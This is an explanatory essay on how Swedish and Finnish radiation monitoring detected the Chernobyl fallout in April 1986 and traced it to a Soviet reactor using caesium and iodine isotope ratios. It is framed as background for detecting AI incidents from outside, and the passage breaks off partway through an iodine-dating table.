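# Sweden's detection of the Chernobyl fallout in 1986, and what it implies for detecting AI incidents from outside

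## What happened between the explosion on 26 April 1986 and the Soviet announcement on 28 April?

An explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in the early hours of Saturday 26 April 1986. The explosion and the fire that followed spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the accident until the evening of Monday 28 April, when TASS, the official Soviet news agency, issued a four-sentence statement. By then, radiation alarms at Forsmark, a nuclear power station north of Stockholm, had set off a search, and Swedish scientists had traced the radiation to a failed reactor somewhere in the Soviet Union.

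### The reactor and what came out of it

A power reactor boils water with the heat released when uranium atoms split. Each split also releases a few neutrons, which go on to split other atoms. The reactor that exploded, the fourth at Chernobyl, was an RBMK, a design that the Soviet Union did not export. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, its core was about 7 metres high and 12 metres across. The core consisted of graphite blocks, with the uranium fuel held in vertical tubes that ran through them. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Water flowed up the tubes past the fuel and boiled, and the steam drove two turbines. To reduce the power, operators lowered control rods that absorb neutrons.

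The debris of split atoms makes the fuel dangerous. Much of it consists of radionuclides, unstable forms of elements that decay at a fixed rate and give off radiation. They build up in the fuel while the reactor runs and normally stay there.

On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The power fell far below the level planned for the test, into a range where this type of reactor is unstable. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running. The power then surged to an estimated hundred times its normal maximum. Fragments of hot fuel met the water and caused a steam explosion that tore the core apart. A second explosion followed two or three seconds later, and its cause is uncertain.

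The explosions threw smoke and debris about a kilometre into the air, and the graphite in the reactor, a form of carbon, caught fire. For days the heat of the burning core drove gases and fine particles upwards, and crews did not put the fire out until about 9 May. Iodine and caesium escape easily from hot fuel, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) describes how they travelled on particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, small enough for the wind to carry over a continent. The larger fragments of fuel mostly came down within 100 kilometres. Radioactive material that settles from the air onto the ground, dry or with rain, is called fallout. In the first days the wind blew north-west, towards Scandinavia.

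### Half-life, becquerel, roentgen, sievert

The half-life of a radionuclide is the time in which half of it decays. It is 8 days for iodine-131 and 30 years for caesium-137. After 80 days, or ten iodine half-lives, only about a thousandth of the iodine is left, while the caesium has decayed by about 0.5 per cent. Caesium therefore remains a problem for decades, long after the first weeks in which iodine is a concern.

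The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that the accident released about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 of caesium-137. A becquerel, the unit of radioactivity, is one atom decaying per second, and a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels. The daily iodine release fell from 704 petabecquerels on 26 April to 204 on the 27th and 150 on the 28th, so about 60 per cent of all the iodine had escaped by the end of the day Moscow made its announcement. Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, found around 20 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre in Swedish dairy milk in the days after the accident, compared with Sweden's limit of 2,000.

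Becquerels describe the radioactive material, and other units are used for a person's exposure to it. The roentgen, an older unit common in the Soviet documents, measures how much X-rays or gamma rays ionise the air at a given spot, and is usually quoted per hour. The sievert measures the dose to a human body, weighted for biological harm. A person exposed to one roentgen of gamma rays receives roughly 10 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert).

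Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4* cites a report by the KGB, the Soviet security service, that put the radiation in the streets of Pripyat, the town built for the Chernobyl workers some 3 kilometres from the reactor, at 0.57 roentgen per hour. That is nearly 6 millisieverts an hour, so a person outdoors would have reached the Swedish limit for nuclear plant workers, 50 millisieverts a year, in about nine hours. Sweden's limits for contaminated food were lower. The national radiation protection institute, SSI, which coordinated the country's response to the fallout, decided that such food should add no more than 5 millisieverts a year to anyone's dose in the first couple of years, and no more than 1 in the long run (SSI, *Chernobyl*, 1986). Around Gävle, among the worst-hit places in Sweden, Jensen and Lindhe give a figure for early May of 400 microroentgen per hour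 and upwards, on the order of a thousand times less than in Pripyat.

### The sequence of events

Accounts of 28 April mix Moscow and Stockholm time. Both cities were on summer time, and Moscow was two hours ahead. An hour-by-hour log of the day at Forsmark, kept online by Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, puts the first alarm at 9 a.m. The log equates 14:00 with noon in Sweden, so it evidently uses Moscow time, which would make the alarm 7 a.m. in Sweden. This fits a report in the Kyiv Post, a Ukrainian newspaper, that puts the alarm just before 7 a.m. Swedish time. According to another Kyiv Post article, the operations manager heard of it at 7:30.

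The sources also differ by a few minutes on the time of the explosion, though this does not affect the account below. The first official account, the Soviet energy ministry's *Urgent Report* (National Security Archive, 1986), puts it at 1:21 a.m. The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, heard 1:30 when it discussed the accident two days later, according to the record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By May, Soviet officials were giving the press 1:23, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also uses that time.

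FOA, Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, ran a network of air-sampling stations built to detect nuclear weapons tests. The last two events in the table come from *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, which New York Times correspondent Schmemann filed from Moscow that night. He does not give the time of the Swedish telephone calls.

| Moscow time | Swedish time | Event | Source |
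|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 01:23 | 25 April, 23:23 | Explosions destroy reactor no. 4 at Chernobyl | OECD Nuclear Energy Agency |
| 26 April, 20:00 | 26 April, 18:00 | Ukrainian government issues a secret order to prepare the evacuation of Pripyat | Higginbotham |
| 27 April, about 13:30 | 27 April, about 11:30 | Evacuation of Pripyat begins | Higginbotham |
| 28 April, about 09:00 | 28 April, about 07:00 | Radiation alarm at Forsmark | Laka |
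| 28 April, about 12:00 | 28 April, about 10:00 | SSI learns of the raised radiation at Forsmark | Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection |
| 28 April, about 15:00 | 28 April, about 13:00 | SSI receives FOA's conclusion: a reactor accident, with air arriving from the Soviet Union | Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection |
| 28 April, before 21:00 | 28 April, before 19:00 | A Swedish diplomat in Moscow asks three Soviet agencies for an explanation; all say they have none | Schmemann |
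| 28 April, about 21:00 | 28 April, about 19:00 | A newsreader on Soviet television reads out the TASS statement | Schmemann |

The Soviet announcement came 67 hours and 37 minutes after the explosion and about 12 hours after the Forsmark alarm. At the press conference in May, Soviet officials gave no reason for waiting until Monday evening and insisted that the notice had been "timely".

The Soviet government evacuated the town of Pripyat more than 30 hours before it acknowledged the accident. On Saturday morning the plant's director, Viktor Brukhanov, signed a report that greatly understated the radiation around the station. Summaries in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that the energy ministry passed on the health ministry's opinion that there was no need to evacuate the town. Moscow formed a government commission the same morning and sent it to the site.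 By the evening the authorities had changed their minds and were collecting 1,125 buses from Kiev and the surrounding area. The buses left on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. TASS now gives the number of evacuees as 47,500.

### The four sentences

The statement was issued in the name of the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government. In four sentences, it said that there had been an accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and one of the reactors was damaged, that work was under way to deal with the consequences, that people were receiving help, and that the government had appointed a commission.

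The full announcement gave no date, so a viewer could not tell whether the accident had happened that afternoon or the week before. It gave no cause and no number of dead or injured. It did not mention radiation, the cloud that had already crossed the Baltic, or the evacuation.

The announcement gave so little information that people read a good deal into its wording, which varies between translations. Aid is going to "those affected" in Schmemann's English version, but to "the injured" in the version published by RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. The second wording amounts to an admission of casualties. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, a report for the news agency UPI, quoted a Western diplomat who took the statement as almost certain proof of a high death toll. In fact, two people died on the first day. Schmemann took the mention of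 a commission as a sign that the accident was serious.

TASS followed up with a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States, including 2,300 accidents and faults that an American antinuclear group had counted for 1979. TASS also claimed that Chernobyl was the first accident at a Soviet nuclear power plant. Schmemann wrote that it was the first the Soviet Union had acknowledged, and that Western experts had reported at least two earlier accidents, at a waste dump in the Urals in 1957 and at a reactor in Kazakhstan in 1974.

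### What the law required

Before the announcement, Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, complained that whoever had released the material was not observing international agreements on warning other countries. Those agreements were limited. Some European states had signed bilateral agreements on speedy notification since 1977, but the general text, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), was only a voluntary model for neighbouring states that wished to make arrangements with one another. Soviet experts had taken part in the meeting that drafted it.

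In the summer after the accident, experts from 62 countries drafted a binding treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted it on 26 September 1986, and it came into force on 27 October. Article 5, reproduced in *On early notification* (2019), obliges a state to report what it knows of the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the cause and likely development, and the general character of the release. Of these details, the TASS statement included the facility and little else. But the treaty might not have led to an earlier announcement. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who had led the commission at Chernobyl, indicated to reporters that September that Moscow might not have disclosed the accident any sooner had the convention been in force,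 according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

In April 1986, no general treaty obliged Moscow to warn its neighbours. Sweden learned of the accident by outside detection, meaning that the people who discovered it had neither caused it nor heard about it from those who did. The Soviet government admitted the accident twelve hours after the Forsmark alarm. The timing suggests that the detection prompted the admission but doesn't prove it, and the admission gave so little detail that it could have left a great deal hidden. How much did the Swedish measurements achieve? And could anything do the same for an AI incident, an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it, if the country where it happened preferred to keep quiet?

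## Who detected the fallout, and why did the news break in Sweden?

A Swedish radiation station on the island of Öland began to register Chernobyl fallout about 25 hours before it was detected on the shoes at Forsmark. On Sunday afternoon, a Finnish research station had a reading too high for its instrument's scale. Instruments in Denmark and Poland also picked up the fallout. But the news broke at Forsmark, on local radio, on Monday morning.

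For a measurement to become news, somebody has to take a reading, interpret it correctly, have the authority to publish it and be willing to do so. The countries around the Baltic got stuck at different steps. Sweden published before it had interpreted the reading correctly, because Forsmark's managers went on the radio while they still believed that one of their own reactors had leaked.

### The morning at Forsmark

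The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection (SSI) briefly described the morning in its August 1986 report. Employees leaving the plant crossed the open ground between the buildings and the gate, where they set off the monitors. Staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings or coming from the stacks. The plant still declared an alert and sent away everyone not needed to run the reactors. SSI heard about the radiation at about 10 a.m., and its emergency group met half an hour later.

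Anders Markgren, deputy head of information at Forsmark, gives a fuller version in *Strålskyddsnytt* (2006), SSI's magazine. Shortly after seven, Clifford Robinson, a chemist at reactor 1, came out of the changing room and set off a walk-through monitor that checks people for radioactive material. The contamination was on his shoes. He had never worn them in the controlled area, where staff might pick up such material, so a faulty monitor seemed the obvious explanation. But a second monitor went off too. At about the same time, Bengt Bellman, a radiation protection technician at reactor 2, learned that the monitors there were also sounding.

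Forsmark had had a false alarm on 6 March, less than eight weeks earlier, and SSI had written a report about it. On 28 April, however, staff could soon rule out a faulty instrument, because several monitors at two reactors were reacting to one person after another. Staff soon found that radiation levels were normal indoors and raised outdoors. They also analysed the contamination, and its composition showed that it came from a nuclear power plant, not a weapon.

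Forsmark, with three reactors on the site, was the natural suspect. Reactor 3 had some damaged fuel, and the staff wondered whether that was the cause. Lars Wahlström, who was in charge of radiation protection, later recalled that they even went inside the chimney to check. In his account, which the Laka Foundation reproduces with its log of the day, he also telephoned the research centre at Studsvik, some 200 kilometres down the coast. The managers there were in their own crisis meeting because they thought the radioactivity came from one of their laboratories.

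Forsmark's managers then followed the plant's emergency plan, raising the alert level at their regular production meeting at 9:30. At 10:15 they informed SSI, the county, the municipality and the nuclear power inspectorate. At 10:30 they had a roadblock set up, and at 11:00 they told everyone without an emergency or operating role, over the loudspeakers, to leave for a decontamination station in the village of Norrskedika. About 800 people had arrived there by noon. They waited for hours while staff checked them for radioactivity, and some had to go home in plastic overshoes. None had received a dose close to the level at which the plant would have had to act. The log also records preparations to shut down the reactors, with oil-fired power stations at Stenungsund and Karlshamn on standby to replace the electricity.

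The plan designated Radio Uppland, the local station, as the main channel for telling the public, and the station's staff had practised for an emergency. At 10:30 Radio Uppland reported a suspected leak at Forsmark and asked listeners to stay indoors until they heard more. Karl-Erik Sandstedt, who ran the site, then admitted in an interview that he could not explain the readings. The Kyiv Post quotes him as saying that "there has probably been a radioactive release, otherwise we cannot explain this radioactivity".

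This broadcast came about two and a half hours before SSI received FOA's conclusion that the air had come from the Soviet Union, so the plant's mistake seems to have sped up publication. Sweden's regional emergency organisation covered only accidents in the Swedish nuclear industry, and only five of 24 counties. If Sandstedt and his colleagues had known at 10:30 that the radioactivity was foreign, their plan for a leak at Forsmark would not have applied, and they would have had much less reason to send 800 people away or call the local radio station. Lena Hjelm-Wallén, a government minister at the time, has since recalled how hard it was for the government to inform the public when it knew so little. Forsmark's managers knew just as little, but they had a procedure that required them to inform the public anyway.

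### Leaving, arriving or fetching something from the locker room

Later accounts disagree about nearly every detail of the first alarm. *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986), a Time magazine article, reports that technicians noticed signals on their computer screens at 9 a.m., which may be the Moscow time of the alarm.

It is also unclear whether people were entering or leaving the plant. SSI's report of August 1986 has them leaving, but *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, a page by the Swedish geological survey (SGU), says the radioactivity came from the shoes of arriving workers. Another report, excerpted by the Laka Foundation, also has them arriving, and adds that there was radioactivity on cars and in puddles. Arrival fits the hour better, since seven in the morning is an odd time for a mass departure. The confusion may come from the monitors' purpose,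 which was to stop staff from carrying contamination out of the plant. Gunnar Bengtsson, SSI's director general in 1986, remembered the alarm as coming from the routine check on people going out. That morning, the check detected contamination that staff had brought in.

Accounts also differ on what Robinson was doing. According to Markgren, he was on his way out of the changing room. In an interview with Radio Sweden, repeated on the website Swedes in the States, Robinson said he had just eaten breakfast and was going to fetch something from the locker room. Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster* describes an unnamed employee coming back from the restroom. Robinson claimed little credit, telling Radio Sweden, "I didn't discover it. I just happened to be there."

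These differences matter little for the explanation, because in every version the monitors found radioactive material that people had picked up outdoors. But the story of the shoes makes the discovery look more accidental than it was, since two networks of instruments in Sweden were already collecting evidence of the fallout.

### Two networks built for weapons tests

SSI ran about 25 stations that measured gamma radiation continuously. According to Jensen and Lindhe, Sweden set them up at the end of the 1950s to monitor fallout from atmospheric nuclear weapons tests. As that fallout declined, the stations mainly tracked variations in natural radiation. Each had an ionisation chamber 2.5 metres above the ground, which measured total gamma radiation without identifying the radionuclides that emitted it.

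The cloud reached Öland and Gotland, islands off Sweden's south-east coast, at about six on Sunday morning. Robert Finck of SSI writes in the 2006 magazine that the reading at the southern tip of Öland crept upwards at first, then rose more and more steeply towards evening. A slide by Rääf, Finck and colleagues in *A panel discussion of questions arising after the recent Chernobyl TV-series* presents this station's curve as the first recording of the accident in Sweden. Stations at Eksjö, Erken and Solna also recorded the rise that Sunday.

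Nobody noticed the rise in radiation at the monitoring stations, only three of which were automated. At the others, a pen recorded the reading on a paper disc that someone normally changed once a week, and SSI could get the figures sooner only by telephoning each station. The staff began collecting the data before lunch on Monday, when they already knew that something had happened, and by 4 p.m. they had figures from the three automated stations. At Erken the level had risen by about a third, from 117 nanosieverts (billionths of a sievert) per hour on Sunday to 154 on Monday. A person glancing at the paper might well have missed such a small change. The largest increase at any station was tenfold, at Umeå in the north, but the cloud reached Umeå later.

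Gotland, which lay in the cloud's path, had no working station. SSI had taken its station down during a move and never put it back, because it was planning to close the whole network. Shortly after 5 p.m. on Monday, Hans Linder, a defence official on the island, reported a reading of 150 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) per hour, about a thousand times the normal level. If the figure was right, the islanders might have to take shelter. The smallest marking on his military instrument stood for about two-thirds of that value, so the reading could easily have been an error, but without a station on the island SSI couldn't check it from Stockholm. FOA's scientists flew out by helicopter and found about 0.2 microsieverts per hour, much the same as in Stockholm.

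FOA's air-sampling network was far more sensitive. At seven sites, large fans sucked air through filters that caught radioactive particles. Laboratory analysis of the filters shows which radionuclides are present, which a gamma station cannot do. But the results were again delayed, because staff changed the filters every two days or so and posted them to Stockholm. The Stockholm filter gave the quickest results because someone could carry it to the laboratory.

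On Monday morning, Ingemar Vintersved of FOA had a filter that had collected particles from the air over Stockholm all weekend. He left it untouched until the middle of the day, which was normal practice. Radon, a natural radioactive gas, leaves short-lived decay products on the filters, and the analysts waited a few hours for these to disappear so that they would not disturb the measurement. Then Vintersved heard on the radio about the radioactivity around Forsmark. He measured the filter, and within about a minute the instrument showed more debris from split atoms than he had ever seen.

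The specialists therefore heard the news from Forsmark through the same medium as everyone else. Vintersved would have found the fallout the same day without it, so the news brought his measurement forward by a few hours at most. Sweden might not have had such a network a few years later. The Air Force still kept aircraft on standby to collect samples after nuclear explosions, but had not used them for this in the 1980s. Bengtsson writes that the 1979 accident at the American plant at Three Mile Island led to large improvements in Sweden's preparedness, but that budgets were falling again by 1986. After Chernobyl the gamma stations got the automatic alarms they had lacked. SSI's *Tio år efter kärnkraftolyckan i Tjernobyl*, a review written ten years after the accident, lists 37 stations, all with an alarm that goes off when the radiation passes a set value.

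### Three Finnish readings before the Forsmark alarm

People in Finland did look at their instruments on Sunday. The country had about 300 stations for measuring radiation outdoors, many more than Sweden, though staff still collected and processed the data by hand. *The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities* (Sipponen, 1988) reconstructs what happened to the readings. Its times are Finnish, one hour ahead of Swedish time.

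At 15:50 on Sunday 27 April, an instrument at a research station gave a reading above its maximum of 0.02 milliroentgen per hour. The staff attributed this to a malfunction. An off-scale reading is easy to dismiss because it provides no figure to compare, and a broken instrument may give the same reading.

The second reading, which was harder to dismiss, came after 20:40 the same evening, when the Defence Forces' station at Kajaani, in the north-east, recorded between 0.07 and 0.1 milliroentgen per hour and reported it to headquarters. That is roughly 0.7 to 1 microsievert per hour, several times what the station at Erken in Sweden showed the next day. It also reached the Finnish warning limit of 0.07 milliroentgen per hour, five to ten times the normal level. An agency that measured radiation above this limit was supposed to inform its own ministry and the other agencies that monitored radiation.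 Headquarters instead checked the data from nearby stations, which did not confirm the rise, and concluded that Kajaani's reading was a random fluctuation of a kind that often occurs when the snow melts in spring.

Comparing one station with its neighbours is a sensible way to find a faulty instrument, but it works badly for fallout that comes down with rain, because a shower can contaminate the ground at one station and miss the next. Raimo Mustonen, deputy director of the Finnish Centre for Radiation and Nuclear Safety, writes in SSI's magazine that rain washed radioactive material out of the air in this part of Finland on Sunday evening. Patchy rain probably explains the lack of confirmation from neighbouring stations, which headquarters took to mean that no fallout had come down.

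The station at Kuhmo, near Kajaani, recorded a third reading, 0.09 milliroentgen, at 7:00 on Monday. It was 6:00 in Sweden, an hour before Robinson's shoes set off the alarm. This time headquarters passed the information to the radiation centre, and the Air Force began to take air samples. The Finnish authorities concluded only after midday that the readings were not isolated. Headquarters told the radiation centre at 13:30, and fifteen minutes later the Swedish authorities announced that they had found raised radiation too.

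False readings were common enough to justify some doubt, though with hindsight the Finns look careless. Sipponen recalls that when a high reading later came from Kotka, on the south coast, the authorities published it at once, and the instrument turned out to be faulty. In its first report on the fallout, *Fallout situation in Finland from April 26 to May 4 1986* (1986), the radiation centre, Strälsäkerhetscentralen, warned that checks on its early-warning monitors would probably lead to corrections. On Sunday the Finns had no quick second test of a different kind. Staff at Forsmark could send another person through another monitor and analyse the dust, but Finnish headquarters had a single reading from one station and no indication of which radionuclides had caused it.

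A strike by a union that represented much of the civil service made things worse. Mustonen writes that almost all the staff of the Meteorological Institute were out, along with some of the radiation centre's. Others were on leave, because civil servants had to take the previous year's holiday by the end of April or lose it. Some measuring stations and a computer needed for weather forecasts were not working. The radiation centre therefore had great difficulty finding out where the air had come from, and relied on an estimate from SMHI, the Swedish meteorological institute. The strikers who worked on radiation monitoring did not return until 30 April.

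### Was Finland silent out of deference to Moscow?

Finland shared a long border with the Soviet Union and took care not to offend it. Western critics called this "Finlandization", and after Chernobyl they applied the word to the country's handling of the fallout. Sipponen writes that Western media gave the impression that nobody in Finland dared to talk about radiation from the Soviet Union or demand an explanation. Journalists at the British newspaper The Observer claimed that more than two weeks after the event the average Finn knew little more than that there had been an accident and that radiation had risen. Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*, a summary of press coverage, quotes Jorma Miettinen, a professor in Helsinki, who complained that Americans thought his country "subservient to the Soviet Union".

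Sipponen calls the Observer's account "a heavy misrepresentation". His main evidence is how much the Finns published. At 16:00 on Monday the radiation centre sent the Finnish News Agency a bulletin about the raised levels, saying there was no danger to health. It also made statements in two radio and four television broadcasts that day. By the end of May the authorities had issued more than 50 press releases and held 15 press conferences. Researchers at the University of Tampere counted 1,428 stories about the accident in twelve Finnish publications within 30 days. On 29 April the Finnish ministries did ask Soviet representatives for more information, with little success.

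The timing supports him. The Finnish radiation centre issued its bulletin four hours before the TASS statement, so it did not wait for Soviet permission. Deference also cannot explain what went wrong on Sunday, because the people who blamed a broken instrument and melting snow did not know that the Soviet Union was involved. But the bulletin is weak evidence of courage, because Swedish authorities had announced their own readings more than two hours before it came out.

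Sipponen attributes the government's reticence to bureaucracy. Finnish rules called for warning the public at 20 milliroentgen per hour and for sheltering at 200. The highest level recorded in Finland, 0.4 at Uusikaupunki on 29 April, was a fiftieth of the lower threshold. The rules did not specify who should take the lead when radiation was unusual but too weak to call for protective measures. A draft directive on informing the public had gone unapproved for years. As a result, no minister took charge, and each agency kept to its own responsibilities. At the government information section's first press conference, on 8 May, the interior minister explained that the authorities now understood the situation and had something to tell.

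He concedes that the agencies were cautious partly because the situation was politically sensitive, so the critics may be partly right. A civil servant who avoids a subject because it belongs to another ministry behaves much like one who avoids it because of Moscow, and the same person may have both motives. The charge is strongest if it concerns what Finland said about the Soviet Union. According to Bowdoin College's summary, the Finns refrained from criticizing Moscow's secrecy, but a government can do that and still publish all its measurements.

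### Denmark and Poland

Denmark played a small part. When SSI contacted the Risø research centre on 28 April, staff there confirmed that they too had measured raised background radiation and contaminated air. This helped the Swedes mainly as corroboration that Forsmark was not the source, because a leak there would hardly have shown up at the same time in Denmark, Finland and along the Swedish coast.

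In Poland, scientists detected radioactive contamination and reported it to the government, which did not tell the public. The country's meteorological institute had monitored the air for contamination at its station in Mikołajki, in the north-east, since 1958, again because of weapons tests. According to Polskie Radio's *40 years on* (2026), the station's staff raised the alarm on 28 April and immediately informed their headquarters and the Central Laboratory for Radiological Protection, both in Warsaw.

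The station's head, Stanisław Leszczyński, recalled years later that he knew nothing about the cause until eight that evening. He thought an aircraft might have lost an atomic bomb or a power station might have exploded. Warsaw radio at first reported a leak from a reactor in Sweden, but Leszczyński could tell this was wrong because the air over Poland was coming from the south-east. People were out working in their gardens on a warm, sunny day, and he considered asking the parish priest to ring the church bells to call the residents together. He gave up the idea because, he said, "the measurement results were confidential."

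Bowdoin College's summary, citing a 1986 New York Times report, puts the Polish discovery of abnormally high radiation a day earlier, on 27 April, before the alarm at Forsmark. Both dates may be right, because the later one rests largely on memories of one station and Poland had several. The cloud had reached Öland by early that Sunday morning, so a Polish reading on the same day is quite plausible.

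Accounts of the reasons for the silence also differ. The scientists said in 1986 that they had feared causing mass hysteria, and the head of Poland's atomic energy agency, Mieczysław Sowiński, defended the decision to keep quiet about the 27 April reading. The historians Polskie Radio cites point to Soviet secrecy, Polish censorship and the government's dependence on Moscow, which had not given Warsaw reliable information. These explanations are compatible, but fear of panic cannot fully explain the silence, because Swedish officials had the same reason to worry and published anyway. Poland differed in that Leszczyński could not publish his own measurements, and those who could were unwilling to contradict or embarrass Moscow. Many Poles learned more about the accident from Western radio stations than from their own.

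Still, the station at Mikołajki did inform the authorities in Warsaw, as the state had built it to do. "The Polish government learned about the contamination from a Polish service," Leszczyński insisted. Polish experts were soon pressing for iodine distribution to protect children's thyroid glands.

### How far each country got

The Soviet Union also belongs in the comparison, because it lacked only the willingness to publish. Officials at Chernobyl had radiation readings on the day of the accident and knew where the radiation came from. The air that reached Stockholm had passed over Soviet Belarus and Lithuania on its way to the Baltic. The table uses Swedish time throughout.

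| Country | First reading | Correct interpretation | Authority to publish | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 27 April, about 06:00, on Öland (unnoticed); 28 April, about 07:00, at Forsmark | 28 April, about 13:00 | Forsmark's managers, under the emergency plan | 28 April, 10:30 |
| Finland | 27 April, 14:50 | 28 April, afternoon | The radiation centre, though no minister took the lead | 28 April, 15:00 |
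| Poland | 27 or 28 April | Station head suspected a bomb or a power station; cause known by the evening of 28 April | The government in Warsaw | Withheld for many hours |
| Soviet Union | 26 April | 26 April | The leadership in Moscow | 28 April, about 19:00 |

Finland was faster than Sweden if both are timed from their first readings. Finland published after about 24 hours, while more than 28 hours passed between the first rise on Öland and the broadcast on Radio Uppland. Sweden looks quick only if the count starts at Forsmark, three and a half hours before the broadcast. That interval was short because the monitors at Forsmark, though much cruder than FOA's filters, sounded an alarm in front of people who had to act on it.

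Sweden also attracted far more attention, largely because of the mistake about the source. Leif Moberg of SSI writes that the early suspicion of Forsmark brought enormous media pressure, with reporting teams from many countries. A nuclear plant sending 800 people away is more newsworthy than a bulletin about slightly raised and harmless radiation.

The Swedes and the Finns would very likely have found the fallout that same Monday even if Robinson and his colleagues had come to work at Forsmark in clean shoes. The Finnish Defence Forces had concluded by 13:30 Finnish time that the readings were real, and Vintersved's filter in Stockholm had yet to be examined. Without Forsmark, the first public report might have been a Finnish bulletin, a few hours later than Radio Uppland's.

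## How did Swedish scientists work out that a Soviet reactor had failed?

FOA learned of the trouble at Forsmark at 12:15 on 28 April. By about 13:00 its scientists had told SSI that a reactor had failed, probably in the western Soviet Union. They had no information from Moscow and relied on an air filter, an instrument to measure it, and wind calculations that had arrived by computer that morning.

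Robert Finck was in his office at FOA when a message arrived on a terminal connected to SSI's computer. In Strålskyddsnytt's *Tema* (2006), he recalls that the sender's name was HAVERI, Swedish for "breakdown", an identity reserved for nuclear accidents. A colleague had written that there had been some kind of release at Forsmark and asked him to come over. Soon after 12:30 he was at SSI's nuclear energy department. Meanwhile, Ingemar Vintersved was measuring the weekend's filter from Stockholm.

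### Why caesium-134 meant a reactor

A bomb and a reactor both split heavy atoms and leave much the same debris. The iodine-131, tellurium-132, barium-140 and caesium-137 in the air over Stockholm that week could have come from either. Finck writes that the scientists determined the source by looking for caesium-134, which forms in reactors but hardly at all in nuclear explosions.

Caesium-134 forms in two steps. When a uranium atom splits, one of the more common fragments has a mass of 133. Over some days it decays from iodine-133 to xenon-133 and then to caesium-133, which is stable. If the caesium-133 stays in a running reactor, some of it absorbs a neutron and becomes caesium-134. Almost no caesium-134 forms any other way, because fragments with a mass of 134 decay only as far as xenon-134, which is also stable. In a bomb, the burst of neutrons ends in about a millionth of a second, long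 before there is any caesium-133 to absorb them.

Fission alone produces caesium-137, so bombs and reactors both make plenty of it. In a reactor, its amount grows roughly in proportion to burn-up, the energy the fuel has produced per tonne. Caesium-133 builds up in the same way, and the more of it there is, the faster caesium-134 forms from it. If burn-up doubles, the fuel therefore contains about twice as much caesium-137 but about four times as much caesium-134, ignoring decay. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 starts near zero in new fuel and rises roughly in line with burn-up, so a reactor that failed in its first weeks of operation would look much like a bomb in this test.

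Vintersved used a gamma spectrometer, which sorts gamma rays by energy. Each radionuclide that emits gamma rays does so at characteristic energies. Caesium-137 produces a peak at 662 kiloelectronvolts, while the strongest peaks of caesium-134 are at 605 and 796. The filter contained caesium-134, so the source was a reactor.

The ratio that the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection (SSI) published comes from a slightly later filter, which FOA ran at Grindsjön, near Stockholm, from 13:25 on 28 April until 10:00 on 30 April. The filter held 0.49 becquerels of caesium-134 for every becquerel of caesium-137. After six weeks the ratio on the ground in Sweden was about 0.6. That autumn, Jensen and Lindhe published preliminary ground measurements from four sites, with ratios between about 0.7 and 1.1, but cautioned that SSI had not had time to examine all the data closely. Even the lowest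 of these ratios is much higher than a bomb would leave.

The ratio can also be used to estimate the fuel's burn-up, the heat produced per tonne of uranium, though nobody needed this on 28 April. Paatero, Kulmala and colleagues (2007), in *Deposition of 125Sb, 106Ru, 144Ce, 134Cs and 137Cs in Finland*, analysed 97 samples of lichen, peat and soil. They found an average ratio of 0.527, corrected for decay to 1 May 1986, and inferred a burn-up of 13 gigawatt-days per tonne. A gigawatt-day is the heat from one gigawatt of power over one day. The fourth reactor at Chernobyl held about 190 tonnes of uranium and produced 3.2 gigawatts of heat at full power, so this burn-up corresponds to about 770 days at full power, or a little over two years. That fits well with the reactor having operated since 1983, although the comparison is rough because the staff replaced fuel while the reactor was running.

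### Dating the accident with two kinds of iodine

To date an event two days old, an analyst needs radionuclides that decay noticeably within hours or days. Caesium decays too slowly, since even caesium-134 has a half-life of two years. The analyst should preferably have two isotopes of the same element, meaning atoms that differ in mass but behave alike chemically. Two isotopes of iodine escape from hot fuel in the same way, travel together and stick to a filter equally well. The Grindsjön filter caught only about a fifth of the iodine-131 that passed through it, which would spoil a comparison between iodine and caesium but does not change the ratio between two iodine isotopes.

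Iodine-131 (half-life 8.0 days) and iodine-133 (half-life about 20.8 hours) make a suitable pair. The example below is an illustration and does not use measurements from 28 April. SSI's list of radionuclides on the Grindsjön filter does not include iodine-133.

In a reactor that has been running steadily for weeks, iodine-133 and iodine-131 each decay as fast as they form, so the ratio of their activities equals the ratio of their production rates. Every hundred uranium atoms that split yield about 6.7 atoms of iodine-133 and 2.9 of iodine-131, a starting ratio of about 2.3. Figures from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency allow a rough check. The agency estimates that the core held 3,200 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,500 of xenon-133. Iodine-133 decays into xenon-133, and in steady operation the two have nearly the same activity, so these estimates give a ratio of about 2.0, close to the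 theoretical value.

Once the chain reaction stops, no new iodine forms and the ratio falls. After *t* hours it is

2.3 × 2^(−*t*/20.8) ÷ 2^(−*t*/192)

where 192 is the half-life of iodine-131 in hours. The ratio halves about every 23 hours.

| Hours since the chain reaction stopped | Iodine-133 left | Iodine-131 left | Ratio of iodine-133 to iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
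| 24 | 45% | 92% | 1.13 |
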